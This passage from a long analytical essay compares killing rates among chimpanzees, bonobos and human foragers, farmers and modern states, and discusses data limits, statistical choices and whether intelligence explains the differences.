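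| Gidjingali, Australia | about 148 | 4% | The share counts only war deaths, in one subgroup |
| Tiwi, Australia | 160 | 10% | The share refers to men aged 25 to 45 killed in war |
| Yahgan, Tierra del Fuego | about 168 | 5.6% | The population was collapsing at the time |
| Murngin, Australia | 330 | 11% | The fieldworker doubled the deaths he had counted |

The two approximate rates are calculated from other numbers in the report, and the rest come directly from the report or from Our World in Data. The median rate is 124 per 100,000 per year, halfway between the rates of the fourth and fifth societies. The median share of deaths is 3.7%, about a quarter of Pinker's 14%.

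The two columns don't always agree. If 3.2% of Hadza deaths are violent and about 3,000 per 100,000 people die each year, the violent death rate should be 96 per 100,000, not 6.6. The two figures come from different studies, although Works in Progress mistakenly presents 6.6 as a conversion of the 3.2%. The Murngin figure is just as doubtful, because the fieldworker, Lloyd Warner, counted 100 war deaths in 20 years, felt sure he had missed some, and reported 200.

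Neither problem affects the median. A Hadza rate of 96 would still be in the lower half, and halving the Murngin rate to 165 would leave it in the upper half. But choosing different societies could change the median a lot.

The eight may be more peaceful than early foragers were. Most recent foragers live in deserts, rainforests or the Arctic, because farmers took the better land. The anthropologist Paul Roscoe argues that early foragers had richer land and lived closer together, which gave them more chances and reasons to fight. He identified ten foraging peoples in New Guinea who lived at more than six times the average density of mobile foragers, and they seem to have been considerably more violent.

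Boehm's list excludes such settled foragers. Thomson and Halstead defend the exclusion by saying that archaeologists have found little trace of them before the last 40,000 years, and clear candidates only in Europe. They also say in Works in Progress that they know of no proper data on settled foragers. Our World in Data does list rates of 240 for the Yurok and 450 for the Modoc, both in California, though these figures come second-hand from old studies.

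The archaeologist Steven LeBlanc adds that states had pacified many foragers before anyone counted their killings. Killings fell among the Andaman Islanders, the !Kung, the Inuit and the Aché as outside authorities took control, which gives his point some support. Australia is the best place to look for foragers who had lived only among other foragers, and its three societies have high rates. But all three are from the north of the continent and may share customs, so they are not three independent cases. Contact could also make violence worse. Lee describes San groups in southern Africa who became formidable fighters because colonial settlers were taking their land.

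The median of 124 could therefore be too high or too low. The evidence is better for the spread, a fiftyfold difference between 6.6 and 330.

### Small farming societies

For small societies that farm for their own use, Thomson and Halstead used Wrangham and his colleagues' 2006 survey, which collected both human and chimpanzee rates. The median is 595 violent deaths per 100,000 people per year, 4.8 times the forager median. Rates vary among these societies too, and Our World in Data lists 140 for the Boko Dani of New Guinea and 1,000 for the Grand Valley Dani.

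Fieldworkers count killings among farmers the same way as among foragers, and in small populations a few deaths again change the rate a lot. Among the Goilala of New Guinea, 29 people died by violence in 35 years in a population of about 150, which gives a rate of 552 per 100,000 per year. Five fewer deaths would have made it 457. Published rates for a single society can also differ. *Reconsidering Violence in Simple Human Societies* (Knauft 1987) describes homicide among the Gebusi of New Guinea as among the most frequent yet reported. Our World in Data gives both Knauft's rate of 419 and a rate of 200 that another writer took from his earlier work.

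War makes short studies of killing rates especially unreliable. Thomson and Halstead cite a survey by Robert Walker and Drew Bailey of 238 violent events that killed 1,145 people in 44 South American societies, most of them in Amazonia. Attacks on people of a different language and culture were 24% of the events but caused 49% of the deaths. These attacks killed a median of two people but a mean of ten, because a few were massacres. A fieldworker will underestimate the long-run rate if they stay for three quiet years, or overestimate it if they ask about a decade that included a massacre.

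It is also unclear whether the 595 includes murders within a group. Wrangham's survey describes its human rates as deaths in fighting between groups, but Thomson and Halstead think some of them include murders within a group, as the !Kung rate certainly does. If the farming rates leave out such murders, the true figure is even higher.

### Skeletons

Archaeologists can study killings among people who lived before farming by checking skeletons for fractured skulls, cut marks and weapon points lodged in bone. They then count the share of skeletons with an injury that was probably fatal. Converting this share of deaths into a killing rate requires the overall death rate, which for prehistory is a guess.

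The largest collection of such counts is a dataset that Gómez and colleagues published in 2016. Thomson and Halstead regrouped the data by whether people farmed. Signs of lethal violence appear on 265 of 13,732 skeletons from before farming (1.9%) and on 646 of 12,477 skeletons from early farming societies (5.2%).

#### Wounds that miss the bone

These percentages are too low, because many fatal wounds damage only soft tissue. In a study of nineteenth-century arrow wounds, only about a third had damaged bone. An arrow in the belly can kill by bleeding or infection and may leave no trace once the flesh has decayed. Strangling and poison may also leave no mark. Even when a weapon did mark the bone, the marked piece may have crumbled or gone missing.

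Thomson and Halstead guess that 20% of killings left no mark on the skeleton and that, for most periods, 30% of the remaining victims later became unrecognisable through decay. They correct the visible share accordingly:

1.9% ÷ (0.8 × 0.7) = 3.4%

The median death rate in five recent forager societies is 3,001 per 100,000 people per year. If 3.4% of those deaths are violent, the violent death rate is 102 per 100,000 per year. The lowest and highest guesses for the violent share, 2.4% and 5.5%, give rates of about 72 and 165.

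They admit that much of this is guesswork, and one of their reasons for the 20% is partly circular. Most injuries on prehistoric European skeletons came from blunt blows, which often strike the head and mark the skull. But an arrow that missed the bone left no mark on the skeleton, so counting those injuries overstates how common clubbing was.

Thomson and Halstead also think most victims had several wounds, which helps their case. If each arrow has a one-in-three chance of hitting bone, someone shot once has a 67% chance of leaving an unmarked skeleton. With three arrows, the chance falls to 30% (0.67³).

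Even if every killer had used a single arrow and half of the marked victims had later become unrecognisable, the true share would be just under 12%, lower than the 15% of Pinker's skeletons with *visible* injuries. The two estimates differ mainly because they use different sites. Pinker's were all multiple burials, which are more likely to contain the victims of a massacre, and at least one, Crow Creek in South Dakota, belonged to farmers. Attackers killed more than 60% of the village there in about 1325.

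Other errors make the count too high. A hunting accident can look just like a murder, and people may have given those who died violently a special burial that preserved their bones.

#### One cemetery

The dataset for the Palaeolithic, the period before about 11,700 years ago, has only 857 skeletons, of which 34 show signs of lethal violence. Twenty-five of those 34 come from Jebel Sahaba, in Sudan, where two burial grounds roughly 13,700 years old contain 98 skeletons. The share of Palaeolithic skeletons showing lethal violence is 4% if Jebel Sahaba is included and 1.2% (nine of 759) if it is excluded.

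One site can matter this much because early burials are so rare. Only 154 of the skeletons are known to be more than 14,000 years old, and two of them are victims. Most of the 154 came from graves of one or a few people, whereas Jebel Sahaba was a long-used cemetery. The people buried there were partly settled, fished, had bows and probably faced a worsening climate. None of this was typical of earlier times, so the site may be exceptional. But similar cemeteries may lie undiscovered, and 154 skeletons are far too few to show whether Jebel Sahaba was unusual.

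Lee draws a stronger conclusion from another survey, in which the archaeologist Jonathan Haas and a colleague covered 2,930 skeletons from 400 sites older than 8000 BC. More than 390 of the sites had no sign of violence, which Lee takes as evidence that early humans were relatively peaceful. But the sites average only about seven skeletons each. If 1.9% of skeletons showed violence, as in Thomson and Halstead's data, a site with seven skeletons would have an 87% chance of showing none, and a site with one would have a 98% chance. We should therefore expect most sites to show no violence even if people killed each other at a rate of about 100 per 100,000, which makes the survey better evidence against frequent massacres than against ordinary murder.

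#### The rise with farming

The same correction raises the 5.2% for early farmers to 9.2%, or about 276 violent deaths per 100,000 per year, which is 2.7 times the rate before farming. Fieldwork among recent peoples also shows a rise, and Thomson and Halstead are more confident that the rate rose than they are of any single rate. They attribute the rise to war. Farmers have stores and fields worth taking, and they can't simply walk away from an enemy.

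The size of the rise depends on a few places. Just over half of the pre-farming skeletons come from central California, where only 1.2% show lethal violence. Excluding them raises the pre-farming share from 1.9% to 2.7%. Of the 646 early farming victims, 268 come from probable massacres, and excluding those lowers the farmers' share from 5.2% to 3.1%. With both exclusions, the two shares are almost the same. The skeletons fit the view that farming brought massacres, but they are weaker evidence that everyday killing became more common.

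### Court records

Historians can use written records to count killings in Europe since the late Middle Ages. English coroners held inquests into sudden deaths, and courts in many places kept lists of people accused of homicide. A historian counts the victims in a town or county and divides by its estimated population.

The number of killings and the size of the population are both uncertain. Rolls have gone missing, and a killer who fled may never appear in trial records. The count also leaves out battlefield deaths. Without a census, the population figure is often little better than an informed guess. If a town had four killings a year and between 10,000 and 20,000 inhabitants, its homicide rate was between 20 and 40 per 100,000.

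Works in Progress credits the growth of capable states with helping to lower European homicide rates after the Middle Ages. Missing records are unlikely to explain this decline, because officials generally became better at recording deaths. The earliest counts therefore probably miss the most killings, and the real decline may have been steeper than the recorded one.

### The twentieth century and today

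Wars and genocides account for most of the twentieth century's violent death rate. Our World in Data follows Pinker in dividing an estimated 180 million deaths by 100 years and an average world population of 3 billion, which gives 60 per 100,000 per year. No good worldwide homicide figure exists for the whole century. Thomson and Halstead guess that homicides bring the total to between 70 and 80, and they use 75.

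Their forager median of 124 is about 1.7 times the world average, and their estimate of 102 from skeletons is about 1.4 times. They don't think this settles which period was more violent, because modern medicine saves many people who would once have died of their wounds. Rates also varied widely between countries. From 1900 to 1990, for example, the rate was about 160 in Germany and 30 in Japan.

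Homicide data are much better for recent years. Governments report their figures to the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which uses them to estimate regional and world rates, as UNODC's *Intentional Homicide* (2026) explains. The quality of the national figures varies, and Wikipedia's *List of countries by intentional homicide rate* notes that poor data may make some countries look safer than they are. Our World in Data's *Homicide rate* (2026) provides a partial check through separate estimates of deaths from interpersonal violence, taken from a study of disease and injury.

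The world homicide rate fell from 5.9 per 100,000 people in 2015 to 5.1 in 2024, according to a United Nations report quoted by Human Progress. Regional rates in 2021 ranged from 15 in the Americas and 12.7 in Africa to 2.9 in Oceania, 2.3 in Asia and 2.2 in Europe, according to UNIS Vienna (2023). InSight Crime (2026) counted at least 108,838 murders in Latin America and the Caribbean in 2025, with a median national rate of about 17.6 and record highs in Ecuador and Haiti.

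Among countries, Works in Progress puts Jamaica highest at 52 and Singapore below one. These rates differ by a factor of more than fifty, as do those of the eight forager societies. Any difference between humans and chimpanzees has to stand out against this variation among humans.

Deaths in war need to be counted separately from homicides, and they change much faster. Works in Progress estimates that violence of every kind killed about 8 people per 100,000 per year between 2004 and 2021. Homicide accounted for roughly 6 of those, leaving an average of about 2 for war and other organised violence. A single year can be far from that average. In 2007, battles and massacres killed only 0.33 per 100,000, according to Our World in Data.

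Thomson and Halstead say that rates before farming were upwards of 13 times those of 2000 to 2019, also using a total of about 8 for the recent period. The skeleton estimate of 102 is about 13 times that total, and the forager median of 124 is more than 15 times. But two decades are a short sample, and one very large war could change the average for the century.

### Rates by type of society

The rates below are deaths per 100,000 people per year. The ranges for foragers and farmers show how much societies differ, while those for skeletons and the twentieth century show the uncertainty in each estimate.

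| Type of society | Rate | Range | What the rate leaves out or assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent mobile foragers, median of eight societies | 124 | 6.6 to 330 | Leaves out infanticide |
| Recent small farming societies, median | 595 | at least 140 to 1,000 | May leave out murders within a group |
| People before farming, from skeletons | 102 | 72 to 165 | Guesses at invisible wounds and the overall death rate |
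| Early farmers, from skeletons | 276 | 192 to 444 | Uses the death rate of recent foragers |
| World, twentieth century | 75 | 70 to 80 | Guesses at homicide |
| World, 2004–2021, all violence | 8 | – | Covers a short period |
| World, 2024, homicide only | 5.1 | under 1 to 52 between countries | Leaves out war |

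## How to compare the two rates

Foragers kill each other about as often as chimpanzees do, people in small farming societies kill more often, and citizens of modern states kill far less often. Whether humans are more or less violent than chimpanzees therefore depends on which human societies you count.

The 2006 survey by Wrangham and his colleagues compared chimpanzees with 32 subsistence societies, ranging from the peaceful Semai to some very warlike groups. The median rate of death in war was 164 per 100,000 per year for hunters and 595 for farmers. The median for killings between chimpanzee communities was 69, or 287 if suspected cases are included. Wrangham says only that the chimpanzee and human figures are of the same order of magnitude. He warns against strong conclusions because a different choice of societies or years would have changed the numbers. Wrangham and Glowacki (2012)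 point out in *Intergroup Aggression in Chimpanzees and War in Nomadic Hunter-Gatherers* that the figure for hunters comes from just 12 groups.

Those rates cover only fighting between groups. For all lethal violence, the best chimpanzee figure is probably the pooled rate of 146. It counts the 13 observed or inferred killings of adults and adolescents from the nine studied communities and, like the forager rates, leaves out infants.

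| Humans compared | Violent deaths per 100,000 per year | Chimpanzee rate (146) divided by human rate |
|---|---|---|
| Recent small farming societies, median | 595 | 0.25 |
| Recent mobile foragers, median | 124 | 1.2 |
| World, twentieth century | 75 | 1.9 |
| World, 2004–2021 | 8 | 18 |

Foragers are the best people to compare with chimpanzees when testing whether the human mind by itself makes killing rarer, because both live without police, courts or hospitals. Wrangham also favors the comparison because each forager society, like each chimpanzee community, often had to rely entirely on its own fighters, with no higher authority to appeal to. He rejects the idea that foragers are suitable because they are closer to nature.

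Wrangham and Glowacki would compare chimpanzees only with nomadic foragers whose neighbours were also nomadic foragers. They know of only seven regions where such people lived side by side, including the Andaman Islands, Tasmania and western Alaska. Existing lists of killing rates mix these foragers with others who lived next to farmers, so nobody has a good rate for the people who would make the fairest comparison.

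Rates from modern states are better suited to asking whether everything people have built up over the centuries has made them safer from each other. Foragers have the same kind of brain as the citizens of modern states, so a difference between the two species' brains can't explain the fifteenfold gap between 124 and 8. The twentieth-century average is useful for judging how dangerous life under states is once the largest wars are included.

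### A misleading comparison with Colombia

One widely reported comparison is almost certainly wrong. Swissinfo's *Lethal violence brings chimps evolutionary perks* reports that Klaus Zuberbühler, a co-author of the 2014 survey, put the chimpanzee rate at about 30 per 100,000 per year, roughly Colombia's murder rate in 2012. The University of St Andrews' *Why chimps go ape* repeats the figure and compares it with Tijuana, Mexico.

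The survey's own numbers don't support this. Wilson and colleagues had 426 years of observation and 58 observed killings. For that to make 30 per 100,000, the average community would need about 450 members:

58 ÷ (426 × 0.0003) = 454

Even Ngogo never had more than about 200 chimpanzees. If we leave out killings between communities, a rate of 30 would still require an average community of 290 to fit the other 37 observed and inferred killings. The true rate is probably several times higher than 30, and a chimpanzee community is a good deal more dangerous than Colombia was.

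### Choices that change the answer

#### Disappearances

Including disappearances can reverse the result. The median for killings between chimpanzee communities is less than half the hunters' median without suspected cases and well above it with them. Including these cases also raises the pooled rate for all killings of adults and adolescents from 146 to 326.

There is a case for counting at least some suspected chimpanzee killings. When raiders kill a forager, survivors can tell an anthropologist about it decades later, but a chimpanzee who dies unseen at the border just disappears from the records. Leaving out every disappearance therefore treats the two species differently. But including every one would count some deaths from accident or illness as killings, so the fair figure lies in between.

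#### Infants

Wrangham and Glowacki report that 51.5% of the 33 known victims of killings between chimpanzee communities were infants and 42.4% were adult males. Including all infants killed from the studied communities, whether outsiders or members of their own community killed them, raises the pooled rate from 146 to roughly 340.

Comparing 340 with the forager median of 124 would be unfair because the median leaves out infanticide. The previous section could estimate the effect of infanticide for only one forager society, the !Kung, where including it nearly doubled the rate, from 42 to 78. Including infants for both species might therefore not change the ratio much, although one society is weak evidence. Infanticide among foragers is usually a parent's decision about a newborn, while infant chimpanzees die in attacks by other members of their community or by neighbours. Someone interested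 in aggression therefore has good reason to leave infants out for both species, provided they say so.

#### War

Only five of the 13 killings behind the chimpanzee rate of 146 per 100,000 per year took place within a community, which gives a within-community rate of 56. This is the rate to compare with human homicide, and it is 11 times the world homicide rate of 5.1 in 2024. Comparing all chimpanzee killings with human homicides gives 29 times instead, because it includes killings between chimpanzee communities but leaves out human deaths in war.

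For the twentieth century, humans compare better with chimpanzees if war is left out. The human homicide rate alone was perhaps 15 per 100,000, about a quarter of the chimpanzee rate within communities. With war included for both species, the human rate was about half the chimpanzee rate.

It is also unclear what should count as war among foragers. In the Andaman Islands in 1858, a society averaged about 450 people, who lived in bands of 40 to 50. A band was about the size of a chimpanzee community, but its neighbours spoke the same language and often married into it. Bands of the same society sometimes raided each other and then made peace, while war with other societies could be permanent. A killing between two friendly bands that have quarrelled could therefore be classed as either a murder or a war death. Counting all lethal violence avoids this problem, which is one reason to prefer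 it.

#### Mean or median

Killing rates differ so much among the nine chimpanzee communities that the choice of average matters more than any other choice in the comparison. The rates below are for each community and include observed and inferred killings of adults and adolescents.

| Community | Killings | Chimpanzee-years | Rate per 100,000 per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kasekela | 0 | 1,806 | 0 |
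| K-group | 0 | 411 | 0 |
| Northern | 0 | 1,408 | 0 |
| M-group | 2 | 2,765 | 72 |
| Ngogo | 1 | 1,152 | 87 |
| Kanyawara | 1 | 617 | 162 |
| Sonso | 1 | 500 | 200 |
| Mitumba | 2 | 198 | 1,010 |
| Kahama | 6 | 50 | 12,000 |

The median of the nine chimpanzee communities' rates is 87. The mean is 1,503, because Kahama, with ten members, counts as much as Ngogo, with 144. Pooling all the killings and all the years gives 146. For the eight forager societies, the mean (122) and the median (124) are nearly the same.

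The median describes a typical community but barely reflects disasters such as Kahama, which are part of the risk. The pooled rate is a better estimate of the risk to a chimpanzee born into an unknown community, because it gives each year of a chimpanzee's life the same weight. There is little reason to use the plain mean of the nine rates.

#### Share of deaths

Chimpanzees look much worse than human foragers by the share of deaths from violence. At Gombe, other chimpanzees had killed 17 of the 86 individuals whose cause of death was known by 2008, or 20%. The median for foragers is 3.7%. Part of this difference may arise because the Gombe figure leaves out deaths of unknown cause. Researchers who witness an attack know the cause of death, but a chimpanzee that falls ill may disappear. Gombe is also only one site, and some human societies have had a much higher share of violent deaths. Among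 the Waorani of Ecuador, who lived by gardening and hunting, violence accounted for 54% of male deaths and 39% of female deaths over five generations. Wrangham and Glowacki describe this as the highest level recorded in any human population.

### Wounds that a surgeon would treat

A stab wound that kills a forager may only put someone in a modern city in hospital for a week, so Thomson and Halstead aren't sure that foragers were more violent than people in the twentieth century.

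They don't put a number on this in their summary, but it is easy to work out how large the effect would have to be. If medicine saves a share *s* of the people who would otherwise have died from an attack, then

rate without modern medicine = recorded rate ÷ (1 − *s*)

Raising the twentieth-century rate from 75 to the forager median of 124 requires *s* to be about 40%, and matching the chimpanzee rate of 146 requires 49%. These shares are plausible for homicides but less so for the century as a whole, because most of the people killed died in wars and genocides, where many never reached a surgeon.

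By the same calculation, medicine could explain the difference between the 2004–2021 rate of 8 and a rate of 124 only if doctors were saving 94% of the people who would otherwise have died. Medicine can therefore explain much of the gap between foragers and the twentieth century, but it is very unlikely to explain the gap between foragers and the present.

Medical care can make killing rates understate violence among apes too. Conservationists released 37 captive chimpanzees into a national park in the Republic of the Congo and monitored them for eight years. Wild chimpanzees attacked many of the males, and the team estimated that 40–50% of the released males would have died without veterinary care. A count of deaths would miss the attacks that these males survived only because they were treated.

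### One killing in twenty years

Suppose researchers watch a community of 50 chimpanzees for 20 years and see one killing. That is 50 × 20 = 1,000 chimpanzee-years of observation, so the observed rate is 100 killings per 100,000 chimpanzees per year. How far could the true rate be from this?

If killings happen independently and at a steady average rate, their number follows the Poisson distribution. Let *m* be the expected number of killings in those 20 years. The chance of seeing none is e^(−*m*), and the chance of seeing at most one is e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*). A 95% interval leaves out values of *m* so low or so high that the result would be surprising.

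- At the low end, one or more killings would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving 1 − e^(−*m*) = 0.025 gives *m* = 0.025, or about 3 per 100,000 per year.
- At the high end, one killing or none would occur only 2.5% of the time. Solving e^(−*m*)(1 + *m*) = 0.025 gives *m* = 5.57, or about 560 per 100,000 per year.

The interval runs from below the world's current homicide rate almost to the median for small farming societies, so the observation is compatible with nearly every human rate in this comparison. Seeing no killings would not rule out much either, because a community of 50 with a true rate of 300 per 100,000 still has a 5% chance of going 20 years without one.

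More observation makes the estimated rate more precise, but slowly. To know a rate to within about 20%, researchers need to record around 100 killings. At one killing every 20 years, that would take 2,000 years of observation across communities of this size, and the 2014 survey had 426 years.

The practical answer is to pool communities. The same method gives an interval of about 78 to 250 for the rate of 146, which is based on 13 killings. The forager median of 124 is well within that interval, so we can't tell from these data whether chimpanzees or foragers kill more. The world rate of 8 for 2004–2021 is far below it. The real uncertainty is larger, because the method assumes that killings don't come in bursts, and they do (six of the 13 happened at Kahama within a few years). Even so, no reasonable widening of the interval would include 8.

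### Does population size explain the difference?

The anthropologists Dean Falk and Charles Hildebolt argued in 2017 that deaths per 100,000 are a poor guide to how warlike a society is. They collected annual war deaths for 11 chimpanzee communities, 24 stateless human societies, 19 countries that fought in the First World War and 22 that fought in the Second. Among the human groups, larger populations lost more people but a smaller share of their members. Larger chimpanzee communities also lost a smaller share, but in their case this was because the number of deaths was unrelated to community size, according to passages quoted by Godfrey (2019) in *Challenging Steven Pinker's Better Angels View of Human Nature*.

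Falk and Hildebolt conclude that people in small societies are more vulnerable than people in states, but no more violent. Falk compares this to walking down a dark alley, where she is in more danger than at a football game, which is not evidence that she is more violent. Scientific American reports that they also conclude that humans have become more violent than chimpanzees, because human war deaths climb as populations grow.

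Pinker called this "mindless curve-fitting". The Soviet Union lost nearly 1% of its people per year in the Second World War and India almost none, which he attributes to Hitler invading the Soviet Union while India was thousands of miles from the main fighting. He also points out that some annual rates in their data were around 4 to 8%, while no country lost more than about 2.5% a year in the First World War or 1.5% in the Second, according to Science News' *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time*. Wrangham accepts that the share of people killed in battle tends to fall as populations grow, but Science News reports that, like Pinker, he thinks many stateless societies are more violent than states.

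#### The scaling laws

A second team fitted formulas to a larger collection of data. Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, used 295 societies to relate population to the number of people in fighting forces, 430 conflicts to relate those forces to deaths, and 65 national records from the two world wars to relate population to deaths directly. They found that

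fighters = 0.10 × population^0.86

deaths in a conflict = 0.04 × fighters^1.18

deaths in a world war = 0.29 × population^0.82

An exponent below 1 means the share falls as the population grows. The first formula gives about 38 fighters in a society of 1,000, or 3.8% of its people, and about 760,000 in a country of 100 million, or 0.76%. The third gives a country with ten times another's population only about 6.6 times as many deaths.

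Oka and colleagues were surprised that the exponent in the second formula was above 1. With that exponent, a force ten times as large goes with about 15 times as many deaths, so bigger wars have more deaths per fighter. They think the most likely reason is that large wars also kill civilians, through massacres and the collapse of food supplies and health care. For example, the Biafran war in Nigeria involved about 150,000 fighters and caused around a million deaths, at most 75,000 of them among combatants.

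They also warn that their own data don't compare the two kinds of society fairly. Their data on the fighting forces of small societies come only from times of conflict, while their data on states include many countries at peace. When they compared small societies with states that were at war or had a military draft, and adjusted for population, they found no significant difference in how many people were involved. This is a good reason to distrust claims that a larger share of people fight in small societies, but it isn't strong evidence that the shares are equal, because there were only 18 small societies and they varied a lot.

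Their results are also consistent with the view they oppose. When they fitted the first formula to small societies and to states separately, the exponent was 0.96 for both, which is not clearly different from 1. Within each group, then, the share of people who fight hardly falls as the population grows. The constant at the front of the formula was 0.08 for small societies and 0.02 for states, so most of the fall seems to be between the two kinds of society. We would expect this if having a state matters, and not only having more people, but both constants are very uncertain.

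#### What a falling share means

Falk is right that a group's high death rate may reflect its enemies' violence more than its own. Kahama had by far the highest death rate of any chimpanzee community, and its members were the victims. Combining the killers' and victims' groups largely removes this problem, because each killing is then counted once across both.

The argument from size is weaker as an explanation of why rates fall, because size alone does not lower a rate. If a thousand villages each lose 1% of their people a year in raids on one another, the thousand villages together also lose 1%. If they unite under a government and the loss falls to 0.1%, something has stopped the villagers from raiding each other. Science News quotes the political scientist Azar Gat as saying that early states reduced violence largely by suppressing murders and blood feuds, and that their armies took only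 a small percentage of the population. Living in a large society may be one way people came to kill less. If so, correcting for size removes part of what we wanted to measure.

Deaths per 100,000 is the correct measure of the risk to an individual, whatever the size of the group, but it is less suitable for judging how willing people are to go to war. But Falk and Hildebolt's data can't show that humans are more warlike than chimpanzees either, because no chimpanzee community is large enough to compare with a country, or even a small town.

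### Attacks that do not kill

Most violence doesn't kill, and the two species differ enormously in their rates of nonlethal attacks. Boehm, who drew up the list of foragers used in the previous section, proposed in 1999 that humans and chimpanzees die at similar rates from attacks by their own species, but that chimpanzees have a much higher rate of nonlethal attacks.

The 2006 survey tested both halves of this. Chimpanzees and subsistence societies had similar death rates, which supported the first half. For the second, Wrangham and his colleagues compared rates of physical attack in two chimpanzee populations with those in one group of recently settled hunter-gatherers, an Australian Aboriginal community where the anthropologist Victoria Burbank had studied aggression. The chimpanzee rates were between a hundred and a thousand times higher, though the researchers called the data preliminary.

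A researcher can follow a chimpanzee for hours and record every blow, but no anthropologist can watch a whole settlement that closely. Fights indoors are easy to miss, especially minor ones that nobody reports, so the measured human rate is probably too low. Even if Burbank missed nine out of every ten attacks, chimpanzees would still have attacked each other ten to a hundred times as often as people did.

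Relying on one human group is a more serious weakness. Killing rates differ fiftyfold among the eight forager societies, and rates of hitting may differ as much. If they do, and this community is the most peaceful, the most violent society would have 50 times its rate. That is still only half the chimpanzee rate, using the lower estimate that chimpanzees hit a hundred times as often as people in this community. So chimpanzees probably do hit more often than humans, but how much more is uncertain. This community may also be unusual because it is settled, since mobile foragers can walk away from a quarrel more easily.

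If both halves of Boehm's hypothesis are right, a human attack is far more likely to end in death than a chimpanzee attack. If the two species had equal death rates and humans attacked a hundred times less often, each human attack would be a hundred times as likely to kill. Thomson and Halstead similarly suspect that high killing rates before farming came from conditions that made human fights unusually deadly, and that people may not have fought especially often.

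Bonobos show the opposite pattern of frequent aggression and extremely rare killings. Harvard Gazette (2024) reports that, over 14 community-years of observation, male bonobos committed about three times as many aggressive acts against other males as male chimpanzees did, and that this held even when researchers counted only physical contact. A count of fights would rank bonobos as the most violent of the three species and humans as by far the most peaceful, while a count of deaths would rank bonobos as the least violent and put human foragers about level with chimpanzees.

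## How to check whether intelligence explains the difference

People today are far more intelligent than chimpanzees and kill each other far less often. But people also have language, weapons, laws and hospitals. They farm and cook, often live among millions of strangers, and mostly raise children in lasting couples, whereas chimpanzees of both sexes mate with many partners. Some of these differences could either raise or lower the killing rate. Language, for example, can help people settle a quarrel or plan a raid.

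With only two species to compare, each of these traits fits the difference in killing rates as well as intelligence does. Recording more killings in these two species would make their rates more precise, but it would not show which trait explains the difference.

It is more useful to compare cases where intelligence is roughly the same but killing rates differ. If the rates differ by a factor of 20 or 50, something other than intelligence must be responsible, and it might also explain the gap between humans and chimpanzees. This can't prove that intelligence has no effect, but it can show how large a difference other causes can produce without it.

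### Bonobos and western chimpanzees

Bonobos and chimpanzees are each other's closest relatives and seem to be about equally intelligent. In tests, bonobos tend to do better at working out what others see or want, and chimpanzees tend to do better with tools.

The 2014 survey found one suspected bonobo killing in 92 years of observation. Wilson and colleagues tested whether the difference from chimpanzees could be due to chance, treating the eastern and western populations separately. Bonobos had no observed or inferred killings, so a simple ratio between the species would have been infinite. The researchers therefore gave one bonobo community an imaginary killing, repeated the calculation for each of the four communities, and averaged the results. Their estimates imply these rates:

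| Population | Killings per community per year | About one every |
|---|---|---|
| Eastern chimpanzees | 0.33 | 3 years |
| Western chimpanzees | 0.021 | 47 years |
| Bonobos, with one imaginary killing | 0.011 | 90 years |

Eastern chimpanzees killed about 30 times as often as bonobos. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large would arise less than once in a thousand times. The difference between western chimpanzees and bonobos could easily be due to chance (p = 0.57), but western chimpanzees might kill anywhere from a fifth as often as bonobos to 20 times as often.

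If intelligence largely determined how often apes kill, chimpanzees and bonobos should not differ thirtyfold, because they are about equally clever. Someone who thinks intelligence creates restraint could reply that bonobos are better at understanding others, and that this is the kind of intelligence that matters. That reply works less well for the difference among chimpanzees, where eastern communities killed about 16 times as often as western communities of the same species. Living conditions may explain much of that gap, because it was no longer clear once the researchers accounted for the number of males and population density.

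Wilson and colleagues suggest that ecology allows bonobos and western chimpanzees to stay together in larger parties, so attackers seldom find a victim alone. Low population density can't be the whole explanation, because two of the bonobo communities lived at high densities.

Female alliances may also restrain male bonobos. *Drivers of female power in bonobos* reports that 85% of the attacks females made together were against males. In two communities, observers saw 57 such attacks on males between 2016 and 2018, and at most two caused injuries. Males sometimes stay away from the rest of the community for weeks afterwards.

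### Bonobos fight, but rarely kill

Male bonobos are aggressive too, but field studies disagree on whether they are more or less aggressive than male chimpanzees. The Harvard Gazette's figure of three times as much aggression among male bonobos came from comparing 12 males at Kokolopori, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with 15 male chimpanzees at Gombe. Bryon, Roth and colleagues (2026) note in *Chimpanzees are not more aggressive than bonobos but target sexes differently* that another field study found more physical aggression among 10 male chimpanzees at Kalinzu, in Uganda, than among 11 male bonobos at Wamba.

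Bryon and colleagues compared aggression in nine groups of chimpanzees and 13 groups of bonobos living in zoos. They recorded 3,243 aggressive acts, 1,193 of them involving physical contact, and found no overall difference between the species on either measure. Male chimpanzees were more aggressive than females, while male and female bonobos were about equal. Aggression also varied a lot between groups of the same species.

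Zoos remove differences in food and predators, which makes the comparison fairer, but they also remove hostile neighbours. Most chimpanzee victims in the 2014 survey came from other communities, so the study is better evidence about quarrels within a group than about killing.

A species can fight often but rarely kill. *Origins of violence* (Majolo, Wakes and Ruta, 2026) compared 100 kinds of primate, including humans. Species that killed adults of other groups were also more likely to kill infants and adults of their own group. But species with more frequent mild aggression, such as threats and chases, were not clearly more likely to kill. The researchers could record only whether killing had ever happened in a species, not how often.

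Two recent attacks show that bonobo violence can be severe. In February 2025, at LuiKotale in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, five females beat and bit a 19-year-old male, Hugo, for about half an hour. *Coalitionary intra-group aggression by wild female bonobos* (Pashchevskaya, Fruth and colleagues, 2025) reports that almost the whole group was present and that even his close maternal relatives did not help him. According to Live Science's *'A forest with bonobos has never been so quiet'*, he had tried to grab an attacker's infant two days earlier. He walked away badly injured and then went missing.

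Pashchevskaya is sure that Hugo died. Nahoko Tokuyama, a primatologist who was not involved, warns that male bonobos have reappeared after months away. Hugo's case would probably be a suspected killing under the 2014 survey's rules. Under Majolo and colleagues' rules, it would count as a killing, because observers saw the attack and the victim then disappeared.

The other attack took place at Kokolopori in August 2024, when four females and a male attacked a female from a neighbouring community. Soon afterwards, a juvenile from the attackers' community was carrying the victim's 52-day-old daughter. The juvenile's adolescent brother dropped the infant and dragged her along the ground. The siblings' mother cared for the infant but may have had no milk, and the infant died the next day. *A lethal incident during an intergroup encounter in bonobos* treats the death as a by-product of the attack,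 since nobody attacked the infant during the fight.

Even if both cases count as killings, bonobos killed far less often than eastern chimpanzees. At the eastern chimpanzees' rate, bonobos would have committed about 31 killings in the survey's 92 years.

### Human societies

Killing rates vary at least as much among people, both between forager societies and between modern countries, and there is no sign that innate ability varies with them.

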